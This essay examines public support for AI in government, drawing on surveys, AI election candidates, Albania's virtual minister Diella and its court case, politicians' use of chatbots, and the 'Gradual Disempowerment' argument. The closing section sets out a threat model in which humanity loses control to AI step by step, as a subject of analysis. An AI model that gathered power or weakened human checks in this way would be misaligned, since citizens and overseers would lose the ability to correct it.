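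The difference in stakes may also explain some of the conflict. Readers of an advice column typically write about families, friends and colleagues, while Bigman and Gray asked about paralysed children and missiles. The same people might accept an AI's ruling on a wedding invitation but want a human to decide on a transplant, even after reading an excellent argument by an AI.

### A health budget

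Political decisions fall between these extremes, and most of them contain a moral choice. For example, a health ministry with €10 million left could buy a drug that gives 20 children with a fatal disease 20 more healthy years each. Or it could run a blood-pressure programme that gives 50,000 adults an average of 0.02 more healthy years, or about a week. The drug would produce 20 × 20 = 400 healthy years and the programme 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. An AI aiming to maximise healthy years would fund the programme, even though the children would die without the drug.

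Estimating the 400 and the 1,000 is a technical task, and an AI might do it better than the ministry's staff. But it is a moral question whether a year of life for a dying child should count the same as a year made up of one week each for about 50 adults. If the child's year counts *w* times as much, the ministry should buy the drug when

400 × *w* > 1,000, or *w* > 2.5

No medical data can show whether *w* should be 1 or 3. If the ministry hands the budget to an AI, either the AI or the people who set its goal will choose *w*.

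Many other policies involve a similar choice. Setting a speed limit means weighing journey times against deaths, and setting a pension age means weighing older people's rest against younger people's taxes. Poll questions seldom mention these trade-offs. The Heartland Institute's question on public policy and IE University's question on parliamentary seats both read as if everyone shared the same goal and the only difficulty were finding the best way to reach it.

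Both explanations predict that support for AI would fall if respondents noticed the moral choice. The mind account predicts a fall for any policy that decides who suffers, while the calculation account predicts the largest fall where the AI harms some people to benefit others. The closest evidence is the insurance study, in which people objected far more to an algorithm that decided on medicines than to one that decided on advertisements. But customers can leave an insurer, and the study did not present the same decision in both technical and moral terms.

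Other evidence suggests that the fall in support might be small. Heartland's question about AI defining people's rights was explicitly moral, and support was only 5 points lower than for AI control of policy, although careless answers may have narrowed the gap. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants preferred an algorithm for redistributing income, which is also a moral decision. But *Hiding Behind Machines* cites laboratory studies in which people hesitated to delegate choices that affected someone else's money.

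People also judge politicians by different standards from friends. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) found that people preferred a friend or spouse who puts those close to them first, but had no such preference for political leaders. In a later study of 23,000 people in 22 countries, summarised by Myers and Everett, leaders gained trust during the pandemic by proposing to send medicine wherever it would do the most good, but lost trust by endorsing harm for the greater good, such as compulsory tracing devices. Voters might therefore tolerate an AI that counts every patient equally, but object if it withdrew treatment from current patients to pay for something more efficient.

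None of the political polls and experiments described so far randomly varied whether respondents read about the moral choice inside a policy. In a simple test, half of the respondents could read that an AI will divide the health budget to produce the most health, and the other half could also read that it will decide whether the 20 children get their drug. The test would need matching versions with a health minister in charge, because people who read about the children may think worse of anyone who has to make the choice.

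## Who is willing, and why

A German study found very little difference in support for AI in government between people who trust politicians and people who distrust them. Pollsters usually explain this support as a protest against politicians. If they are right, people who distrust politicians should be keener on AI. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported that Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on IE University's 2021 survey, described a "decades long decline of belief in democracy as a form of governance" and said that politicians were getting the blame. The survey results did not compare support for AI by trust in politicians.

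### Distrust of politicians

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,115 members of an online panel chosen to represent Germans aged 18 to 74. Participants rated six uses of AI on five-point scales, and their answers fell into three pairs:

- **Administration:** AI does routine or complex work in government offices.
- **Assistance:** AI informs ministries or helps members of parliament to decide.
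- **Replacement:** AI takes decisions that politicians would otherwise take, or stands for election.

Only routine office work scored above the midpoint. About 10% of participants scored three or higher on replacing politicians, whereas IE University had found 46% of Germans in favour of AI seats in parliament. König suspects that the IE question, by offering a smaller parliament, attracted people who were unhappy with politics. Some of those in favour may therefore have been expressing distrust of politics rather than support for AI.

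König also measured satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politicians, and trust in five institutions, including parliament and the parties. None of these clearly predicted support for AI in administration or assistance. People who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to see AI replace politicians, as were people with less trust in institutions when König analysed trust separately from the other two measures. He calls the evidence for a link with political discontent weak, and thinks it very unlikely that citizens would turn to AI for rescue if politics got worse.

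The link may be weak partly because distrust of politicians can both raise and lower support for AI. A voter who thinks ministers are corrupt may want AI to replace them, but may also expect those ministers to choose the AI. Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a "trust transfer" between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use, so people who trust their leaders tend to trust the leaders' AI too.

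In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the British experiment on the sense of losing control, trust in government averaged only 3.01 out of 7 across all versions, yet 49.0% of answers favoured less AI in government and 19.3% favoured more. Most participants had just read about problems with AI, which surely raised the share favouring less. But the question was also about AI used by "this government", and people who distrust a government have little reason to give it better tools.

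American studies of a related question, whether to develop AI at all, do not support the protest theory either. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that trust in the organisations that might build or manage AI did not predict support for developing it. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people who thought most others can be trusted were more supportive than those who thought one can't be too careful (averages of 1.11 and 0.89).

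A narrower version of the theory is that people distrust the other party's politicians, not politicians in general. *Ad Machina* hypothesizes that people prefer their own party to an algorithm but may see an algorithm as less partisan than their opponents. If so, support for AI should be highest among people whose party lost the last election. American data suggest the opposite. In a Heartland Institute poll taken while President Trump was in office, his strong supporters were more than twice as likely as his strong opponents to want AI to control policy. Republican support for developing AI also appears to have overtaken Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won. Neither result is a proper test, since the Heartland poll has serious quality problems and the second result is about support for developing AI, not for being governed by it.

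Views about AI may also change views about politics. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports research showing that people who see AI as replacing human labour become less satisfied with democracy as a result and take less part in political debate about technology. Discontent with democracy could therefore correlate with attitudes to AI even if it doesn't make anyone want an AI government.

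### Unhappy with politicians, attached to democracy

Jonsson's remark conflates support for democracy with satisfaction with how it is working, which surveys can measure separately. In Britain, the share of people who think democracy is a good way to govern rose from 76% in 1999 to 90% in 2022. Yet only 17% of people in the UK were highly satisfied with how their political system was working, according to King's College London's *UK satisfaction with politics internationally low* (2023). Bobby Duffy, who directs the institute behind the research, warned against mistaking unhappiness with recent results for a loss of support for the system.

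Evidence from other countries is less reassuring. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) found that a median of 77% across 24 countries thought government by elected representatives was good. But the share calling it *very* good had fallen significantly since 2017 in 10 of the 22 countries with earlier data.

People can also approve of both democracy and an apparent alternative to it. In the UK, 90% thought democracy was good and 61% thought it would be good for experts to make decisions instead of the government, so at least 51% must have thought both (90 + 61 − 100). Presumably few of them wanted to abolish elections. Lopes (2025), in *Support for Democracy*, notes that support for a strong leader tends to fall when people have to choose between a strong leader and democracy, and in one 2024 survey only 14% of Britons chose the leader. Polls about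 AI in parliament have the same weakness, since people can approve of the idea without wanting to give up democracy.

### Experts, and politics out of sight

Technocratic attitudes, the view that experts should make political decisions instead of elected politicians, look like a better explanation than distrust. An AI that weighs evidence and has no party resembles the ideal expert. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse described a related wish in *Stealth Democracy* (2002). They argued that many Americans would happily have less say in politics, as long as neutral people governed and spared them the quarrels. Later studies cited by König classed about a quarter to a third of Finns, and more than a third of people in Spain and the UK, as stealth democrats.

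König tested whether ideas like these predict support for AI. He measured five conceptions of democracy and compared them with willingness to let AI replace politicians:

| Conception | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views, and decisions that citizens can keep contesting | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the people's one true will | Lower |
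| Technocratic | Experts who find the best decision from knowledge | No clear difference |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians whom citizens leave to govern | Higher |

The liberal conception of democracy had the strongest link to views on giving AI political authority. König's interpretation is that AI finds the best route to a fixed goal, while liberal democracy is partly an argument about what the goals should be. People who value that argument see that they would lose it, so they have more to object to than people who think politics exists to deliver what they want, by whatever method.

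The result for technocracy is surprising. König suggests that when people say they want experts to rule, they picture human experts. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues that helps explain why this would matter. Human experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand, to question and to hold anyone accountable for.

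This finding is open to some doubt because König's technocracy measure was only acceptably reliable, and one of its three statements, taken alone, showed a weak positive link. Technocratic people were also more favourable to AI that *assists* politicians until König controlled for how much participants liked AI in general. If technocratic people like AI because it resembles expertise, that adjustment removes part of the connection he was looking for.

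Stealth democracy combines a wish for neutral decision-makers with a wish not to have to follow politics. König didn't measure it directly, because the usual questions mix it with anger at politicians. Among König's measures, the technocratic conception is closest to the first wish and the post-democratic conception to the second. Only the post-democratic conception predicted support for replacing politicians with AI, so AI government may appeal to people less for its expertise than because they wouldn't have to follow politics.

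For the two more modest uses of AI, people's ideas about democracy hardly predicted their support. The best predictor by far was general optimism about AI outside politics. Good experiences with AI at work or in shops may therefore lead people to welcome it in the tax office, but wariness of AI could also make them resist its use in government. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more concern than excitement about AI across 25 countries.

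Together, König's measures, including age, education and ideology, accounted for 41% of the variation in support for AI in administration and 35% for assistance, but only 16% for replacing politicians. Much of that gap could be noise, because most people answered near the bottom of the scale and many had probably never considered the idea. Still, knowing someone's politics, schooling and view of democracy does little to predict whether they would accept an AI minister. König's survey predates ChatGPT and covers only one country.

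### Populists and authoritarians

A second article by König, *Populismus versus majoritärer Relativismus* (2022), separates the populist idea of democracy from dislike of elites. People who believed in a single true will of the people tended to support AI in high-level politics less, although populists might be expected to welcome anything that gets rid of the political class. Someone with this belief wants politics to express the people's will directly, and an algorithm that calculates the best policy has no obvious role in that.

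Populism and majoritarian relativism were both associated with support for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, and relativism was the better predictor. The party's supporters therefore probably include people with opposite reactions to AI. Some may oppose AI authority because they want the real voice of the nation, while others may accept it if it lowers their energy bills. A poll that compared parties would show only the average of these reactions.

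The second attitude may be widespread. The Democracy Perception Index 2026, described in Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), found that people in most countries see improving living standards and well-being as democracy's main purpose. More than two thirds of people worldwide also said that having democracy was very important to them, so people can judge democracy by its results without wanting to replace it.

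There is less evidence on authoritarian attitudes. Many people say they want a forceful leader. In Ipsos' *Support for populist ideas remains strong* (2025), 47% of respondents across 31 countries wanted one that "breaks the rules". But none of the studies discussed here measured both that wish and support for AI rule in the same people. Vittori and Paulis (2024) wrote that it was unclear even how far authoritarian people want human experts to replace politicians. People who want experts in charge are typically dissatisfied with politics, and some studies find that they are further to the right or less interested in politics.

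People who approve of a strong leader and people who support AI authority may be different groups, since their education seems to differ. In 15 of the 24 countries Pew surveyed, less educated people were more likely to approve of a strong leader, while support for AI authority in Europe has tended to be higher among the more educated.

### An old wish with a new object?

People wanted to take decisions away from politicians long before there were polls about AI. In the World Values Survey, an international study that has run since 1981, respondents say whether it would be good to have "experts, not government" make decisions, or to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. The share of Americans in favour of experts making decisions rose from 34% in 1995 to 52% in 2017, and the share in Britain rose from 41% in 1999 to 61% in 2022.

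The table shows figures from King's College London's *Democracy in theory and practice* (2023) alongside the share who favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm in IE University's 2021 survey. The World Values Survey figures are from 2017 and 2018, except those for the UK, which are from 2022.

| Country | Experts should decide | Strong leader | Highly satisfied with political system | AI seats in parliament |
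|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 41% | 57% | 75% |
| Spain | 57% | 23% | 18% | 66% |
| Italy | 39% | 32% | 12% | 59% |
| Poland | 59% | 16% | 18% | 55% |
| France | 48% | 23% | 13% | 52% |
| Sweden | 37% | 19% | 32% | 47% |
| Germany | 37% | 24% | 36% | 46% |
| United States | 52% | 38% | 12% | 40% |
| UK | 61% | 24% | 17% | 31% |

Across the seven European countries, average support is almost the same for experts (48%) and for AI seats (51%). AI may be the latest alternative to politicians for the half of the public that has long wanted one.

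But support for AI is not higher in the countries that like experts. The UK is first in the table for experts and last for AI, while China is joint last for experts and first for AI. The correlation across the nine countries is −0.33, and with so few countries it would have to be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant. Support for a strong leader has a correlation of 0.28 with support for AI, which turns slightly negative without China. Satisfaction with the political system has a correlation of 0.47 with support for AI seats, the opposite of what the protest theory predicts, but this falls to −0.13 without China.

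Comparisons between countries cannot show what individuals think, and the surveys are several years apart. Support for rule by experts also changes over time. In Germany it fell from 57% in 2013 to 37% in 2018. Pew found that support had risen in most countries since 2017 and thinks the pandemic may be part of the reason, which means the pandemic could also have raised the later British figure.

König's study of individuals is consistent with the country figures, though. The old wish for rule by experts probably makes people more willing to *consider* an alternative to politicians, and helps explain why an outlandish proposal can attract half of respondents. But it does not appear to extend automatically to AI, since many people who would let a panel of professors run a ministry would not let a program run it.

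### Age, sex, education and familiarity

Across surveys, the most consistent difference is between men and women. Men were 9 points more favourable in both IE University's 2019 survey and the Heartland poll, and König found women less supportive of AI in administration. He suggests this may be because more women work in the public sector and might fear for their jobs, but he had no data to test this.

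Studies disagree about age. In 2019 IE University reported no significant difference between age groups, although it published no figures by age for that question. Later editions of its survey mostly found more support among younger people, with the largest gap for the voting app in 2024. But the questions had also changed, and an avatar or an app would probably appeal more to young people than AI making "important decisions". After accounting for optimism about AI, which is higher among the young, König found older people slightly more favourable to AI in administration. Young people may therefore support AI in government mainly because they like AI. König suggests that older workers worry less because automation has less time to threaten their careers.

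British evidence is mixed on whether young people's enthusiasm is part of a wider impatience with democracy. People aged 18 to 24 were about three times as likely as those over 64 to approve of army rule (19% to 6%). But King's College London's *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (2025), a response to a poll released by the broadcaster Channel 4, reports that only 13% of Generation Z in a large academic panel wanted a strong leader without parliament and elections.

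More educated people are usually more favourable to AI. This was true in IE University's 2019 chart and in König's results for administration, and *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (2023) found that education was associated with positive attitudes to AI in both "full" and "flawed" European democracies. In the Heartland poll, less educated people were more favourable, though careless answers may explain this.

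Ideology has no consistent effect on willingness. IE University found no effect in Europe in 2019, but in the Heartland poll American conservatives were about twice as favourable as liberals. The left and right may not have settled positions on AI government yet. If so, party leaders and technology billionaires could still lead their followers to support or oppose it.

The role of familiarity is hard to interpret. In König's data, people who said they knew more about AI were more optimistic about it (a correlation of 0.36), but knowledge clearly predicted support only when he left general attitudes to AI out of the analysis. Learning about AI may make people like it, as the day of deliberation in Norway suggests, or people who like AI may read more about it. The Swiss surveys showed that exposure alone is not enough.

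### China and Britain

Chinese respondents were more than twice as favourable to AI seats as British ones. One explanation is that they extended their trust in the government to AI. Most Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey were highly satisfied with their political system, and those asked about AI seats may have assumed that the state would run the algorithm. Trust in the government would also explain the low Chinese support for experts, since that question asked about experts *instead of* the government. However, some people in China may be reluctant to criticise the government in a survey.

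Another explanation is a general liking for machines. In the 2021 survey, 56% of Chinese respondents and 20% of Europeans would rather order cafeteria food from a robot than from a person, and 71% of Chinese respondents and 42% of Europeans supported facial recognition in daily life. This matches König's finding on AI optimism. Chinese citizens would also give up less under the proposal, because they do not choose their national legislature in competitive elections.

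British reluctance is harder to explain, because Britons had little confidence in their existing institutions. King's College London's *UK has internationally low confidence in political institutions, police and press* found that only 23% had confidence in parliament and 24% in the government. Britons may value having a local member of parliament whom they can write to or vote out, but French and American voters have local representatives too, and France was 21 points more favourable. A bad experience with an algorithm may also have contributed. In August 2020, five months before the survey, the British government abandoned exam grades set with the help of an algorithm after students protested. No published data are available to test either explanation. A general dislike of machines explains the reluctance poorly, because Spaniards were no keener than Britons on robots in cafeterias but were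 the most favourable Europeans to AI in parliament.

With about 250 respondents in each country, a difference of less than about 9 points between two countries could plausibly be due to chance. The gap between China and the UK is far larger, but 14 of the 36 pairs among the nine European countries differ by less than 9. The online panels in China and the UK may also be unrepresentative in different ways. A country's ranking can change completely with the question, as Spain's did between the 2021 survey and the 2024 voting app.

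## AI candidates, an AI minister and everyday deference to chatbots

Since 2018, candidates in Japan, Britain and the United States have run for office promising that AI would shape or make their decisions, giving a few voters a real choice rather than a hypothetical poll question. Of the three best-known candidates, the most successful won less than a tenth of the vote.

### Candidates who promised to let AI decide

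| Candidate | Election | Promise | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, Tokyo, April 2018 | AI would analyse residents' petitions and city data to set policy | 4,013 | 9.3% |
| Steve Endacott ("AI Steve") | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | A chatbot would collect residents' ideas, local people would vote on them, and Endacott would follow the result | 179 | 0.3% |
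| Victor Miller ("VIC") | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, August 2024 primary | A chatbot would make every decision and Miller would carry it out | 327 | 3.0% |

Only Miller offered to let AI make all his decisions in office. His "Virtual Integrated Citizen", a customised version of ChatGPT, would read the council's papers and decide how to vote, while Miller attended the meetings and signed the documents. He would have had no legal obligation to follow its decisions, and voters could have removed him at the next election. During the campaign OpenAI shut down the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to rebuild it, which showed that a private company could disable the chatbot more easily than voters could remove it.

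Endacott's scheme hardly counts as government by AI, since residents would have made the decisions. It is closer to IE University's 2020 question about an avatar than to the university's question about giving seats to an algorithm.

These results are weak evidence that voters reject AI. All three men were little known and had no established party behind them, and candidates like that usually do badly whatever they promise. Many voters never heard of the idea, and some who did must have taken it for a joke. Others may have liked it but not wanted to waste a vote. If a quarter of Cheyenne's voters had liked the idea of an AI mayor, Miller would have got his 3% even if only 12% of them had voted for him (0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03). The votes he did get are just as hard to interpret, because people also vote for novelty candidates to annoy the other candidates.

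The Tama election allows a rough comparison between Matsuda and an ordinary challenger, because only three people stood. The sitting mayor won 34,603 votes and the other challenger won 4,457, 444 more than Matsuda. The promise of AI does not seem to have hurt Matsuda much, though voters who disliked the mayor had only two other candidates to choose from.

The main cases of 2025 and 2026 also came from Japan. The Path to Rebirth, a small party with little power left after it failed to win a seat in two elections in mid-2025, announced that September that an AI would become its leader. A doctoral student would be the nominal leader, and the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources but would not dictate members' views.

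Team Mirai, founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, proposed a smaller role for AI and did much better. It uses AI to gather and sort public comments on its policies, but people decide what the policies contain. The party won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 in the lower house in February 2026. These results fit the surveys in which people prefer AI as an assistant, but Team Mirai also had a capable leader, a national campaign and policies unrelated to AI, so its voters were not necessarily endorsing its methods.

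### Diella, minister without powers

Albania's government went further than any of these candidates, without asking voters, when the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence in September 2025. Diella has an actor's face and voice and appears in traditional dress. It started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's computer systems, built it on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft.

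*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports Rama's promise that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The promise had an obvious appeal. Channels TV noted that Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and that the mayor of the capital, Tirana, was in detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts. A program has no relatives to favor when it awards contracts, so Rama was in effect offering better throughput legitimacy.

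Diella's legal position rested on short passages in two presidential decrees. The first appointed Rama and made him responsible for creating and running a virtual AI minister. The second appointed his cabinet. Neither gave Diella a budget, a ministry or authority to sign contracts.

**Powers in practice.** Five months after the appointment, Shehu reported that Diella was still a chatbot working within set limits. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. By then the government had announced 83 more virtual assistants, for members of parliament, and received an innovation award in Dubai.

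**Responsibility.** Rama answered for Diella himself. When he introduced its video speech to parliament on 18 September 2025, he said the decree had made Diella part of his own responsibilities, so it could address members only during his speaking time (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). This makes clear who is accountable for Diella, but that person is the politician whose discretion it was supposed to limit. Rama also jokingly called Diella his daughter and stressed its loyalty (Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*). Loyalty to the prime minister could conflict with Diella's job of judging tenders impartially.

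### Objections in parliament and in court

The speech included a complaint that people had called Diella unconstitutional, and the line "this has hurt me". Opposition members protested so loudly that the session, which was meant to include a debate on the new government's programme, ended after 25 minutes. Socialist members approved the programme with 82 votes, and the opposition did not vote. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's group, called Diella a propaganda fantasy. Sali Berisha, the party's leader, who faces corruption accusations, asked who would control Diella.

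An analysis published by European Western Balkans (2025) raised a more serious version of Berisha's question. It argued that AI oversight of tenders would be promising in a thriving democracy, but that Albania's ruling party had captured nearly all state institutions and the AI minister merely extended Rama's style of rule. An AI minister cannot act as a check on a party if that party controls the agency that writes its software.

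The Democrats also argued in court that an algorithm at the cabinet table undermined the constitution's rules on the structure of government, because a program cannot take responsibility for its choices. Thirty-nine members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) published the announcement, in which the court considered three grounds on which it might have reviewed the decrees:

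- The court can review general rules. But it found that these passages affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and it had not directly harmed them.
- It can check whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office. But despite the decrees' wording, Diella did not hold one.

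The full judgment followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judgment describes Diella as a program that processes procurement data, has no legal capacity, and is legally neither a minister nor a ministry. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

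The court ruled against the opposition but agreed with much of its argument. It let the decrees stand because they had not given the AI any authority, and it added that the use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Giving an AI a minister's authority in Albania would therefore take more than a decree, and quite possibly a change to the constitution.

The judgment gives less protection against informal power. If Diella one day ranked the bids for a road and an official approved the top one every time, the official would provide no real oversight but would still be the legal decision-maker. A court looking for a formal transfer of power could easily miss Diella's influence.

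### Diella in late 2026

Diella was supposed to keep public tenders clean, but AKSHI, the agency behind it, soon faced a corruption investigation. In December 2025 a special court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest as prosecutors investigated alleged corruption in contracts for the state's computer systems. Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, names the director general and her deputy among them, and describes suspicions that officials used threats and illegal tricks to steer tenders worth millions of euros to friendly companies. The agency was still under investigation on Diella's first anniversary (ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)). The case doesn't show that Diella rigged any tenders, but it does show why who controls the system matters more than whether the system can take a bribe.

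Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as an assistant on a website for a year, and that nobody told her she would become a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

More than a year after the appointment, AI in procurement was still mainly a plan. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected its use to start that autumn, according to Abc News' *"Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi", Ibrahimaj* (2026), but the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives her target as autumn of the following year. By mid-November the government had released a video in which Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të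 Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama had also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", to work alongside Diella (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Albania has never been near the fourth degree of delegation, but if these assistants start to screen bids, it will have moved from an AI that advises citizens on paperwork to roughly the second or third degree.

It is unknown whether Albanians wanted any of this, because no national poll on Diella appears to have been published and IE University's surveys did not cover Albania. Rama's Socialists won their fourth consecutive election in May 2025, but he unveiled the minister four months later, so the victory was not a mandate for it. The protests in parliament are also a poor guide to public opinion, because they came from politicians who oppose most of what Rama does. Diella therefore provides almost no evidence of what a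 public will accept, although it is good evidence of what a government will announce.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Far more people have privately asked AI about politics than have voted for an AI candidate. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the 2024 general election. They found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice. In the same election, AI Steve won one vote in 300 in his constituency.

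Voters can look something up with a chatbot without deferring to it. A voter who asks what two parties would do about rents may check the answer and then vote as she always has. In experiments by the same researchers, people who questioned a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web, so for many voters the chatbot may just have replaced the search engine.

Comparable figures for the elections of 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, but that figure includes sport and weather as well as politics, and does not measure whether anyone voted differently.

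The quality of chatbots' voting advice has had more attention. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave four chatbots the profiles of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each voter. The chatbots put either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GreenLeft–Labour first more than 56% of the time, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions. The regulator warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

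The two favoured parties together won about 29% of the vote at the election. The comparison is loose, because the imaginary voters were not a sample of the Dutch public, but it suggests that few voters were simply doing what a chatbot told them. The risk is greater in a close race. If one voter in 20 took a chatbot's advice, and a fifth of those voters switched to the same party as a result, that party would gain one percentage point (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). The liberal party D66 came first in the Dutch election, ahead of the Party for Freedom by less than one point.

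People who ask a chatbot for voting advice still cast their own vote, so this is the first degree of delegation. The app in IE University's 2024 survey would have gone further by casting the vote for them. But the difference is smaller if a voter copies the chatbot's answer onto the ballot without reading the reasons.

### Leaders who consult AI

Politicians ask chatbots for advice too. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should consider the complete opposite.

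The criticism was harsh given how little Kristersson had admitted. The newspaper Aftonbladet accused him of falling for the technology oligarchs' AI psychosis. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could make people overconfident in it, and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister did not share sensitive information and used the tools only for rough guidance.

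Dignum's remark is an objection about input legitimacy. It needs some defence, because Swedes did not vote for Kristersson's speechwriters or economists either. But he can dismiss a human adviser who misleads him, and a parliamentary committee can question that adviser. Also, if hundreds of ministers and officials consult the same two or three chatbots, a bias in one of them can tilt many decisions in the same direction, which no single economist could do.

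The reaction to Kristersson is not a measure of public opinion, because it came from editors and professors, and most Swedes may not have minded. His use of AI also became known only because he mentioned it. In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, which became public in March 2025 only through a freedom of information request by the magazine New Scientist. If leaders are ridiculed for admitting that they take advice from AI, others have a reason to keep quiet about it, and voters will find it harder to judge how much their government relies on it.

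### Losing control without a handover

Diella had a title and no visible power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the reverse, AI that acquires power without anyone granting it a title. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future with no rebellion by machines and no decision to let them rule. The argument runs roughly as follows:

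1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and complain. They also do so because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. As AI gets cheaper and better than people at this work, each company or ministry gains by using it. Those that hold back fall behind.
3. Institutions that need people less can afford to ignore them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, instead of taxes on wages, has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Some oil-rich states already show this pattern.
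4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies run largely by AI can pay for lobbying, and media made by AI can shape what voters want, which weakens the means by which people might have corrected the problem.

Each step in handing authority to AI can be reasonable. A tax office that automates its audits saves money, and so does the next office to do it. If a ministry's staff make 1,000 kinds of decision and hand a tenth of the remaining kinds to AI each year, they will still make about 350 after ten years and about 120 after twenty. Each year's change would have looked routine, and the minister would never have announced a transfer of power.

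The argument goes further than the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe, in which one office becomes dependent on its AI. Even if every office could technically switch its system off, competition might make that impractical, because a country that went back to human officials and human-run companies would become poorer than its rivals and perhaps unable to defend itself.

The best objection is that people would have AI helping them too. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, citizens can ask whether their influence is shrinking and what to do about it, and a few hundred million people with expert advisers should be harder to sideline than people are today. They would still have their votes and property. On this view, people would gradually lose control only if AI did not really serve its users, which is the familiar alignment problem, or if people kept ignoring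 good advice.

This reply seems strong against the idea that people would fail to notice, but it is weaker against competition. An honest adviser may tell a minister that her country will fall behind if it keeps its human auditors, and tell a neighbouring country's minister the same. The advice would be right in both cases, and both countries would end up more dependent on AI than either wanted. They could agree to hold back, as states have done with some weapons, but better advice does not guarantee an agreement. Much also depends on the second step, because if employers and armies still need people for a good part of their work, people keep the bargaining power that the argument assumes they lose. The whole chain is a forecast, and nobody has yet observed a state go through all of it.

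### What a poll cannot ask about

Nearly all the polls on AI and political authority ask about one deliberate transfer of power, such as giving AI parliamentary seats or command of the armies. If control passes in small steps instead, no one will ever ask the public that question. People can refuse the transfer in a survey and still use a chatbot to choose a party and live under a government that uses one for its budget. Two thirds of participants in *Global Dialogues* said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, but they may never face that choice as a single decision.

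The opposite error is to infer from widespread chatbot use that people secretly want AI government. People who approve of each small step towards it might still stop well short of letting AI govern.

Pollsters could measure public willingness better by asking about the next step rather than the final one, such as whether an official should have to read a file before signing what the AI proposes. They could also tell respondents what their government already uses AI for, since many do not know, and ask whether they would want people to take back any of that work. Some of the most useful figures would come from governments rather than the public, including how often officials overrule an AI, how many decisions no person reads, and how long an office could keep working with the AI switched off.
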